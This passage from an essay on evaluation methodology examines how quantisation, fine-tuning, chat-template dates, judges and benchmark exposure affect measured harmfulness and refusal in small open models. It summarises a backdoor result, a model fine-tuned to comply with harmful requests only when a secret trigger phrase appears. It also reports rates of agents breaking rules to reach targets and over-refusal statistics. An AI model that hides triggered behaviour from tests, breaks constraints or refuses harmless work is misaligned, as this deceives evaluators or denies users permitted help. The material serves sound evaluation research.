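| The fine-tuned variant, quantised | Shows the result that users of that build will get |

To make the self-trained copy, the evaluator has the starting model answer the training questions, then trains it on those answers with the same settings and seeds as the variant. If the copy loses as many refusals as the variant, the learning rate or another setting is the likely cause. If only the variant loses refusals, the evaluator should look at the content and style of its training answers. When the training task is itself harmful, the evaluator also needs a control trained on the same prompts with good answers, as in EMERGE.

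Each model is tested on both harmful and harmless prompts, because safety data or a repair may make it refuse more harmless requests. A short test of ordinary tasks shows whether the model can still answer properly. Questions that are unrelated to the training topic and request nothing harmful are used to check for emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning can also hide harmful behaviour from a test. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase was present. The model gave harmful output on 4.2% of test prompts without the phrase and on 63.3% of the same prompts with it. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find this behaviour with a standard prompt set.

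The model's maker should run the full set of prompts again on the quantised variant. If only that variant fails, the maker can quantise the model differently without repeating the fine-tuning. If the 16-bit variant fails, the maker should change the fine-tuning data or settings, or apply a repair, and then repeat all the tests at both precisions.

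## How long a result stays valid

A stored file of weights doesn't change, so a careful test result stays valid for that build as long as someone can run it the same way. Most readers, however, want to know about the model they can download today, which may have new weights, run on different software, or score differently on a new test. An evaluator comparing results from March and October has to rule out changes in the software and the test before concluding that the model itself became safer.

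### Software that changes the prompt

Llama-3.2-3B's chat template inserts a date into every prompt, so Kaya had to hold that date constant to keep runs comparable. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined six models and found that the templates of five read the computer's clock: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Granite-3.3-8B, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-20B. The template of the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, gives 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies another date.

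Evaluators rarely record the date that a model's template puts in the prompt. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven evaluation programs and leaderboards, and none fixes this date by default. They also read 16 conference papers that ran models with such templates. Thirteen named the graphics card, but none gave the date in the prompt. The date of the run can't be used instead, because the two can differ. For example, the Open LLM Leaderboard tested Llama-3.2-3B on 27 September 2024, but the prompts in its logs are dated 26 July.

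Zahran and colleagues tested how the date setting affects safety results, using 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked against Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. When they reran the prompts with that date, all 786 replies were identical to the originals. With eight other dates drawn at random from 2024 to 2026, only 68% to 85% of the prompts still worked.

Much of this apparently large effect comes from choosing prompts that had already succeeded. Suppose a model gives harmful output on 80 of 400 prompts, and a new date makes 12 of those replies harmless and 12 others harmful. The rate is still 20%, but an evaluator who reruns only the 80 successful prompts will find that 68 still work and may report that the attack has become 15% weaker.

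The date had less effect on prompts that had not been selected by outcome. On 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from XSTest, no date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed the refusal rate of any of the six models, although a test of that size could miss a small shift. In the four models that don't reason before answering, an average of 1.0% to 2.5% of outcomes differed between two dates. The date therefore seems to change individual outcomes more than the overall refusal rate. If the original model is run in June and the variant in October, some labels will still change for reasons unrelated to the weights.

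A second study, *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026), measured accuracy instead of refusal. It tried dates throughout 2024 on nine models and found none that was consistently better or worse. An evaluator can therefore choose any recent date, as long as every run uses it and the report states it. In the same study, the date affected Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy slightly more than batch size, numerical precision or the graphics card did. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day flipped about as many answers as changing the batch size. Unlike these other settings, the date changes without anyone touching the setup.

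Updates to the runtime also change replies. In a pilot by Zahran and colleagues, upgrading the Transformers library from version 4.48.2 to 4.55.0 changed 10 of 32 replies and 2 labels.

An evaluator can detect most software changes with little effort by saving the full tokenised prompt that the model received and comparing it with the prompt that the new setup produces. Any difference points to the template or a default setting. If the prompts match, the evaluator can regenerate about 100 replies with greedy decoding and compare them with the originals. When Kaya did this with unchanged weights and software, all 100 replies from each of two models matched token for token. In a setup that stable, a single different reply shows that something has changed, although the change may not matter.

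A conversion tool can be checked by converting the same original again and comparing the stored weights. Comparing only the file hashes can raise a false alarm, because a new version number in the file's header changes the hash even if every weight is the same.

### Tests that age

Changing the judge can change the result even if the model stays the same. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about social groups. The model's harmful-output rate was 0.11% when Llama-3.3-70B judged the replies and 1.12% when Qwen2.5-32B did. Its over-refusal rate was nearly the same under both judges, at 8.61% and 8.71%. The judges disagreed mostly about replies with disclaimers or partial help, so switching judges is riskiest when measuring harmful output.

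An evaluator can check whether a new judge changes the measured rate by giving it the old replies. Because the replies are the same, any change in the rate comes from the judge. Comparing both judges with human labels on a sample then shows which is more accurate. This check is possible only if someone kept the old replies. The reverse check, giving new replies to the old judge, is possible only if the old judge is still available. An open-weight judge can be archived, but the three commercial models whose votes Le Jeune and colleagues used can become unavailable when their providers retire them.

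Test prompts become less reliable once they are public because developers can train on them, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Phare's public test questions and AdvBench are both exposed to this. It is unknown how much this has lowered scores on refusal tests, and good measurements are hard to find.

An evaluator can check whether familiarity with public prompts makes a new model look safer by writing new prompts that match the public ones in topic and difficulty, keeping them private, and running both sets on an old and a new model. Suppose the old model gives harmful output on 20% of the public prompts and 21% of the private ones, so the sets are about equally hard. The new model gives harmful output on 8% and 17%. Its rate is 12 percentage points lower on the public prompts but only 4 points lower on the private ones. About 8 points of the apparent progress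 may therefore come from familiarity with the public set.

### Does one release stand for its family?

New weights are the most obvious reason a result stops being valid. Developers sometimes release them under the old name, and comparing the hash of a fresh download with the archived hash reveals the change. A template stored in a separate file needs its own hash, since a developer can revise it without changing the weights. More often, the new weights are a new generation of the model, and the old result may not apply to it.

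Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on four prompt collections and concluded that behaviour is more stable within model families than across them. They write that, for the generations they tested, a single snapshot "appears reasonably representative" of models with the same line of safety training. They add that their data cannot show whether this will hold for future generations.

Their own figures for three generations of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models give this mixed support:

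| Measure | Llama 2, 3, 3.1 | Qwen 1.5, 2, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, ToxiGen | 6.6%, 17.1%, 8.6% | 3.2%, 2.7%, 3.3% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 10.4%, 11.1%, 3.7% | 0.9%, 2.9%, 0.8% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 9.8%, 4.2%, 3.8% | 2.4%, 3.1%, 0.4% |
| Harmful output, OR-Bench | 0.0%, 0.3%, 0.5% | 4.3%, 0.3%, 0.2% |

Every Llama model refused more harmless prompts than every Qwen model on the three collections in the table and on the fourth. An old Llama result was therefore a fair guide to which family would be more cautious, but a poor guide to the over-refusal rate. On ToxiGen, Llama's rate rose by more than 10 percentage points from Llama 2 to Llama 3, then halved. The paper's discussion gives only the first and last values, 6.62% and 8.61%, which makes the family look steadier than it was. Qwen's harmful output on OR-Bench fell by more than 90% in one generation.

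The statistical tests don't support the claim either. Al Hasan and Biswas used an analysis of variance, which compares the gap between family averages with the spread inside each family. The differences between families were not significant for over-refusal (*p* = 0.07) or harmful output (*p* = 0.14). The over-refusal result can be reproduced from only six numbers, the ToxiGen rates in the table. Even a significant difference would not have shown stability, because two families can have different averages while both vary widely from one release to the next.

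They also report a very low variance of 0.12 for Qwen's over-refusal. The same calculation for Llama gives about 31, or a standard deviation of 5.6 points. For harmful output on ToxiGen, both families score so close to zero that their results have little room to vary, and switching the judge changed Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than the three Llama generations differ from one another. To support a claim of stability, an evaluator would set an equivalence margin in advance and check each pair of successive releases against it. With a margin of 5 points, Llama fails this check twice on ToxiGen.

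*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) also found large jumps in refusal rates between some successive releases. The newer unmodified model's rate was higher than its predecessor's by 13.1 points in the Qwen pair, 17.9 in the Mistral Small pair and 16.4 in a pair of small models, but no higher in the Gemma and OLMo pairs.

Tests of larger and proprietary models show that behaviour can change sharply after staying stable between versions. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. Results for versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable, but version 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, up from 32.9%. After the first two tests, an evaluator could reasonably have skipped the third and missed this change.

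Measured harmfulness does not consistently rise or fall from one model version to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measured how often models acting as agents broke rules to reach a target. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the rate fell in five and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than the noise, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% and GPT's from 6.3% to 21.2%. The rate for a pair of mid-sized Qwen models rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, which could be chance. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models but more in a newer Qwen model.

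Testing only the first and newest releases in a series can miss a worse one in between, as it would for Llama on ToxiGen. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found the same problem with the security of generated code. Three developers' models appeared to improve from the first version to the newest, but the middle version was worse than the first. A claim about a family's trend therefore needs results from at least three releases, and preferably all of them.

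### How old the evidence is

Many studies published in 2026 test models from 2023 or 2024. Kaya's dates from November 2026, but two of its three models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, came out in September 2024. The newest Qwen generation in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit is also Qwen2.5. Old models are worth testing while people still run them, and many people do. But the results say little about the models that have replaced them until someone repeats the tests:

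| Finding | Models behind it | Repeat on a model released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size has no consistent effect on harmful output | Many families, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | Qwen3.5, but with rates too close to zero to show a trend |
| 4-bit weights can shift refusal in either direction | Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 | None known |
| A low-precision cache can remove refusals | Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 | None known |
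| Harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusal | Llama 2, Qwen3 | None known |
| Training on harmful medical advice changes other behaviour | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5-9B, only with reasoning off |
| Refusal can jump between releases | Llama 2 to 3.1, Qwen 1.5 to 2.5 | Newer Qwen models; no rise in Gemma |

The lack of repeats matters most for quantisation. Quantisation raises measured harmfulness in some models and lowers it in others of the same age, so there is no basis for predicting which it will do in a new one. The finding that each build needs its own test is more likely to last, because rounding errors will differ between builds of any model.

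### When to test again

Age alone is no reason to repeat a test. If the hashes, the saved prompts and a sample of regenerated replies all match, a two-year-old result still describes the build. When something has changed, the amount of work depends on what it was:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New generation, size or fine-tuned version; any change in the weights | Full rerun |
| New quantised build or different cache precision | Full rerun |
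| New default system prompt; reasoning switched on or off | Full rerun |
| New runtime version, graphics card or batch size | Short paired check |
| Small formatting fix in the chat template | Short paired check |
| New date in the prompt | Set the archived date; if it is unknown, short paired check |
| New judge | Judge the archived replies again, with human labels for a sample |
| New model trained after the prompts became public | Full rerun with private prompts added |

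A full rerun covers all the harmful and harmless prompts and includes a new check of the judge. The short paired check runs the same weights in the old and new setups on a random sample of those prompts. As with the stored jailbreaks, rerunning only the earlier failures would make almost any change look like an improvement, so the sample has to be random.

About 210 harmful prompts is a reasonable size for the check. If 6% of labels change, as in the Transformers pilot, and the true rate stays the same, a check of this size has an 80% chance of showing that the rate has moved by less than 5 points. If the check can't show that, the evaluator does the full rerun. One reply per prompt is usually enough with greedy decoding. In Larsen's data, a single greedy reply matched the majority label 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single reply sampled at a temperature of 1, so a check that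 uses sampling needs several replies per prompt.

None of this is possible without an archive from the first test, which should contain:

- the weights themselves, with their hash
- the chat template, the date and every prompt in tokens
- the exact versions of the runtime, conversion tool and libraries, with the hardware, batch size, sampling settings and seeds
- every reply, including the harmless ones
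- the judge's weights or version, its instructions and all its labels, with the human labels

The replies are the hardest part to share because some contain harmful material. Kaya published the code and every label but released the replies only to researchers who ask. Anyone can check the statistics, but only researchers with access to the replies can apply a new judge to them. Restricting access is better than deleting the replies for safety, because deletion would make it impossible to judge them again.

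## What an evaluation of one model can claim

A test of one model file gives direct evidence about that file. Any wider conclusion holds only if other models behave the same way, and the evidence on size, quantisation, fine-tuning and new releases shows that they often don't. An evaluator can still draw some firm conclusions from a single model, but can't conclude from it that small open models in general answer one harmful request in five.

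### From one build to future models

| Claim about | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This build under these settings | One full run on the exact file, with a judge checked against human labels |
| The original | A run of the developer's 16-bit release |
| The family | Every size and at least three generations, with each result reported |
| Small open-weight models | Models from many developers, chosen by a stated rule, with an estimate of how much they differ |
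| Future models | A record of correct predictions about new releases, made before anyone tested them |

The last row is the hardest because nobody can sample models that don't exist yet. An evaluator could publish a predicted range for each new release, test the model when it appears, and count how often the result falls inside the range. Ten predictions tested this way would be better evidence about the next release than ten more tests of old models.

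Even the first row covers two different claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The same distinction applies to harmful output. If a build gives the same reply every time and the labels are correct, 80 harmful replies to 400 requests is a rate of exactly 20% on those requests. For similar requests in general, the 95% interval runs from 16% to 24%. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

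Keller and colleagues use results from 22 large commercial models to generalise from a set of questions to other questions. The same reasoning applies to generalising from a set of models to other models, but a single-model study has a sample of one model.

Claims can also be too broad for reasons unrelated to the choice of model. Kadadekar restricts his conclusion to the outcomes and software he measured, and notes that he did not test privacy leaks, attacks spread over several turns, attempts to extract a hidden prompt, or any language except English. Kaya limits claims about models just as strictly: "Each result applies to the build that was tested."

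### What one model is enough for

An evaluation of one model can show that a behaviour occurs. If a 4-bit copy writes a usable fraud email and a person confirms it, later tests of other models can't overturn that finding. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red teaming, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour, often serves as this kind of existence proof and doesn't need a rate.

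Evidence that a model can produce harmful output does not establish how often it does. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, a request effectively counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the second had one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Both figures support the claim that the model can produce harmful output, but a user who asks once needs the rate for single replies.

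A single model can also disprove a universal claim. Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B build became less compliant at 4 bits, which refutes the claim that 4-bit quantisation always makes models more compliant. Kadadekar's nine builds count against the rule that a quantised model that keeps its text quality also keeps its refusals, and one build would have been enough if its labels were correct. Labelling errors matter more here than when estimating an average, because a single wrong label can create a false counterexample. A person should therefore read the replies behind any counterexample.

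Third, a paired test with a control build can show that a change had an effect in the one model tested. This works for quantisation because the tested file is the whole treatment, but a claim about a fine-tuning recipe needs several training seeds. In Fraser and colleagues' Llama experiments, results from different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one seed might have missed the average rise in harmful output at the higher temperature.

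### What stays unknown

Testing one model can't show how common a behaviour is. If an evaluator finds a fault in one randomly chosen model, the fault could be present in anywhere from 5% to 100% of models, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the evaluator doesn't find the fault, it could still be present in up to 95% of models. To bring that upper limit below 10%, the evaluator would have to test 29 randomly chosen models and find the fault in none of them.

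The same problem affects rates. Al Hasan and Biswas report results for five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same prompts, OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmful output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

An evaluator who tested only one of these models could have reported that models of this size almost never give harmful output, or that they do so nearly a third of the time. The model's over-refusal rate would not have helped much to predict its rate of harmful output, since the correlation between the two across all 21 models in the study was −0.03.

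### Why more prompts don't help

Psychologists have long argued about this problem. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised experiments that tested a small set of words on many people and then drew conclusions about language in general. A result that holds across people can still depend on the particular words. Yarkoni (2022) extended the criticism in *The Generalizability Crisis* to tasks, research sites and other features of a study that researchers treat as if they didn't vary. In one of his examples, dozens of laboratories used the same video to test whether describing a robber's face makes it harder to recognise. The large number of participants made the result precise for that video but gave no information about how the effect varies between videos.

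A safety test with thousands of prompts and one model has the same weakness. The error in an estimate of the average shift across models has two parts:

standard error = √((*b*² + *w*²) / *k*)

Here *b* is the between-model standard deviation of the true shift, *w* is the within-model error (the standard error of the shift measured in one model), and *k* is the number of models. Using more prompts reduces *w* but does not affect *b*.

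Take a between-model standard deviation of 7 points and a within-model error of 1.75 points on 400 prompts. Ten models with 400 prompts each give √((49 + 3.1) / 10), or about 2.3 points. One model with all 4,000 prompts gives √(49 + 0.3), or about 7 points. The total number of prompts is the same in every row below:

| Models | Prompts per model | Error within each model | Error of the average | Typical 95% interval |
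|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 7.0 | None |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 5.0 | ±63 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 3.5 | ±11 |
| 10 | 400 | 1.8 | 2.3 | ±5.2 |
| 20 | 200 | 2.5 | 1.7 | ±3.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.2 | ±2.5 |

The intervals in the last column are very wide for small numbers of models because the evaluator has to estimate *b* from the same few results. With one model, there is no spread to estimate it from. Ordinary software would still print an interval of about ±1 point for one model tested on 4,000 prompts. That interval is right for that model but nearly 13 times too narrow for a claim about small models in general.

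The table makes 40 models look like the obvious choice, but each extra model also costs time for downloading, converting and checking. If setting up a model costs as much as running *c* prompts, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of prompts per model:

prompts per model = (*w* × √*n* / *b*) × √*c*

where *w* is the within-model error on *n* prompts. With the numbers above, *w* × √*n* is 1.75 × 20 = 35, and dividing by 7 gives 5. If set-up costs as much as 400 prompts, the best number is 5 × 20 = 100. A budget equivalent to 8,000 prompts then pays for 16 models with 100 prompts each, for an error of 2.0 points, or for ten models with 400 each, for an error of 2.3. The gain is small, and with only 100 prompts the result for each separate model is too rough to use. Around 400 is a sensible compromise for anyone who also wants to know which models shifted.

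A study may use just one set of prompts or one judge, as well as just one model. If every model answers the same prompts, a peculiarity of those prompts can push all the shifts the same way, and adding models won't average it out. The same is true of a peculiarity in the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that some judges favour particular systems, and that adding judges reduces this error but adding test items doesn't. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that researchers vary choices such as the model and the scoring method, or report how sensitive the result is to them.

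### Predicting a fourth model

People who read about an average shift usually want to know what will happen to the model they use, and that is harder to estimate. A prediction interval gives a range for one new model:

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the measured shifts and *t* is a multiplier that grows when there are few models.

Kaya's three free-start shifts at 4 bits were −2.3, −10.3 and +3.8 points. Their mean is −2.9 and their standard deviation is 7.1. For three models, *t* is 4.30, so the calculation is

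−2.9 ± 4.30 × 7.1 × √(1 + 1/3) = −2.9 ± 35

and the interval for a fourth model runs from about −38 to +32 points. The test of three models is therefore almost no help in predicting the next one. The 95% interval for the average across models is narrower, at about −20 to +15, but still includes large changes in both directions.

Kaya also ran the three models on SORRY-Bench, where the shifts were +3.2, −5.0 and +3.8 points. These shifts are closer together, but the prediction interval for another model still runs from −24 to +25 points.

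Much of this width comes from having only three models. If ten models had the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would shrink to about −20 to +14. Further models would narrow it only slightly, because with a standard deviation of 7.1 it can't get much narrower than ±14 around the mean. Testing more models makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between models, so someone who runs a particular build still has a reason to test it.

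The formula assumes that shifts roughly follow a bell curve and that the fourth model comes from the same population and is given the same test. Three results are too few to check the curve's shape or estimate its width with any precision. A measured standard deviation of 7.1 from three models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 4 to 44. Some of the 7.1 is measurement error. Kaya's intervals imply a standard error of about 2 points per model, which would leave a between-model standard deviation of about 6.8.

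A cruder calculation doesn't need the bell curve. If the order of the models is random, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest shift, and equally likely to have the lowest. The fourth model's shift therefore has a one-in-two chance of falling outside the range of the first three. The range would need to cover 39 models to have a 95% chance of including the next one's shift.

### Models are not a random sample

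Both calculations assume that the tested models were drawn at random, but evaluators pick models that are popular, easy to download and small enough for their hardware. Kaya's three models all have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and two of them are Qwen models. A prediction interval calculated from them applies, at best, to other models that someone might have picked in the same way.

It is hard to tell which way this selection pushes the result. Popular models may have had more careful safety training, which could make their refusals more robust. Makers of quantisation tools also test their software on these models. Kadadekar's results give reason not to rely on the calculated range. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 44 points of judged refusal. If all those lost refusals became compliance, the shift would exceed the upper end of the interval from Kaya's data, although the prompts and tools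 were also different.

Related models add less information than unrelated ones. Suppose an evaluator tests five models from each of two developers, and the shifts of models from the same developer correlate at 0.5. The average over these ten models is about as precise as an average over 3.3 independent models, and the between-model part of the error is 3.8 points, compared with 2.2 for ten independent models. Testing one model from each of ten developers would be a much better use of the same effort.

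The evaluator also has to decide what population "small open-weight models" refers to. If measured harmfulness doesn't change in nine rarely used models but rises by 10 points in one model with half of all users, the average change is +1 point across models and +5 points when weighted by use. A developer of quantisation software may care about the first average, and a regulator probably cares more about the second, although reliable figures on use are hard to get.

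A better way to sample models is to list the original instruction-tuned models below 10 billion parameters that meet a stated threshold for use, then draw from the list at random, with a limit on the number from any one developer. A random draw from all the files on Hugging Face wouldn't solve the sampling problem, because many are near-identical copies.

### The case for studying one model

The simplest argument for single-model studies is that testing takes a lot of computing time. Kaya's logged runs for three models took about 108 hours on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. Someone with one laptop and a few weeks may have to choose between studying one model well and ten badly, and the average of ten poor tests scored by a faulty judge would be misleading.

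Testing a single model also gives the evaluator more control. Different models have different templates, system prompts and ways of refusing, and a judge that works for one may fail for another. With one model, the evaluator can keep all of this constant and change only the weights.

Controlled comparisons within one model make it possible to study mechanisms. Kaya needed more than a dozen builds of a single model to show that the direction of its shift depended on the pattern of rounding errors. Testing one build each of a dozen models would have given a better estimate of the average shift, but wouldn't have explained it.

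But a mechanism can also be specific to one model. In Xu and colleagues' cache experiments, studying only Gemma-2-9B would have produced a convincing explanation and a repair that failed on Qwen2.5-7B.

A single study can reasonably cover one model and leave other researchers to repeat it on others. Readers could eventually combine many small studies to estimate an average across models that no single study could, but at present the studies overlap too much for that. Larsen, Kharinaev and colleagues, Twagirayezu and Mitra, Xu and colleagues, and Al Hasan and Biswas all tested Llama 3.1 8B. This repetition is useful for checking methods, but it adds only one model to the sample.

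Results must also be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. The 89% and 31% in their example did not meet the first condition.

An evaluation can be invalid because of its prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests. Models complied 31% to 52% of the time without any attack, but some requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one and plainly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. Averaging a compliance rate from this set with one from a stricter set would produce a number with no clear meaning.

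A comparison between models can also fail because the judge's errors differ between them, even when its overall accuracy is the same. In one example, the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% when both true rates are 50%. Pooling single-model studies therefore requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, which few studies publish.

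Selective publication is also a problem. If researchers write up a model only when its shift is significant, the average published shift will be larger than the true average. A single-model study with a null result is therefore worth publishing.

On balance, single-model studies are worth doing, but many of their conclusions are too broad. Testing one model is the right way to show that an effect can happen, measure it in that model or find out why it occurs. It is also enough for a company that ships one model file and wants to know about that file. These reasons do not justify a title about "small language models" in general.

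### The opening claim, rewritten

Provided that a person has read some of the flagged replies, the testers in the opening case could write:

1. "This 4-bit build, identified by its file hash, gave harmful answers to 80 of 400 requests by our judge's labels, or 20%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 24% for similar requests under the same settings."
2. "A human reader confirmed usable harmful content in some of these answers, so at least one 4-bit copy of a small open-weight model can produce it."
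3. "We did not test the 16-bit original, other sizes or other developers' models, so we cannot say how common this behaviour is among small open-weight models or whether quantisation contributed to it."

Running the original model on the same 400 requests would provide a measured shift to replace the last part of the third sentence. This would take less work than any other improvement to the study, since the prompts, judge and setup already exist.

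### What to report

Official guidance now covers parts of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what they can claim, and to check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (results hold outside the test conditions) and reproducibility. But it leaves out refusal testing and the interpretation of results, where an evaluator of harmfulness most needs help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft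 with a section on analysis and reporting, but that draft also covers benchmark tests in general.

For a test of harmfulness in small models, the report should give:

- the main claim in one sentence, naming the builds or the population it covers
- the file hash and the full record of the setup for every build
- how the evaluator chose the models, how many developers they come from, and any models tested and then dropped
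- the source of the prompts, the number of independent requests among them, and the languages and kinds of harm they cover
- the rule for counting a reply as harmful, the number of replies per prompt, and how they combine into one rate
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with the number of human labels behind them
- each rate and shift with its interval, and whether the interval allows for new prompts, new training runs or new models
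- over-refusal, and the share of incoherent replies
- the result for the control build
- the number of comparisons, and which ones the evaluator planned before seeing the data
- for several models, every model's result, the between-model standard deviation and a prediction interval
- where other researchers can get the labels and ask for the replies

The item on intervals would correct most overbroad claims. An interval such as "20% ± 4 points" allows for variation across prompts but not across models, so a reader can mistake it for a complete account of the uncertainty.

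### Designs for three budgets

An evaluator with one model and about a week can test the original, the build people will run and an 8-bit control, using 400 harmful prompts and at least 250 harmless ones. Kaya's 207 steps of building, generating and judging took 108 hours, or about half an hour each. This design has 14 steps (two conversions, six sets of replies and six rounds of judging), so it would take roughly seven hours of machine time for a 3-billion-parameter model. Reading and labelling replies takes most of the week. The results support claims about this build and about how it differs from its original.

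**Ten models and a month or two.** The evaluator repeats the first design on one model from each of ten developers, using the same kind of 4-bit build. At Kaya's pace this takes about three days of machine time, and longer for models near 10 billion parameters. If the models differ as much as in the worked example, the average shift will have a 95% interval of about ±5 points. That is narrow enough to detect or rule out a large general effect of this quantisation method, but not to settle whether a small one exists. The evaluator also needs about 100 human-labelled replies per model to check whether the judge fails on some of the models, and this labelling is likely to be the main expense.

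**Forty or more models and a funded team.** The team draws the models at random from a published list and makes two different 4-bit builds of each, because differences between builds of one model would otherwise look like differences between models. It uses 200 prompts per model and at least two judges from different developers. The analysis can then use a mixed model, which estimates the average effect and the variation around it together:

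log-odds of a harmful reply = baseline + model + prompt + *q* × (average shift + this model's own departure from it)

Here *q* is 0 for the original and 1 for a quantised build. A full analysis adds similar terms for the build and the judge. Using log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) also prevents the negative rates that a simple interval can include when a model almost never produces harmful output. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model of this kind to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks, although it measures task success, not harm.

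With 40 models, the interval for the average shift would be about ±2.4 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of judges. The team should then predict the shifts of ten more models before testing them. If the 95% prediction intervals are sound, nine or ten of the shifts should fall inside them. If only six do, the list probably mixes kinds of model that need separate estimates.
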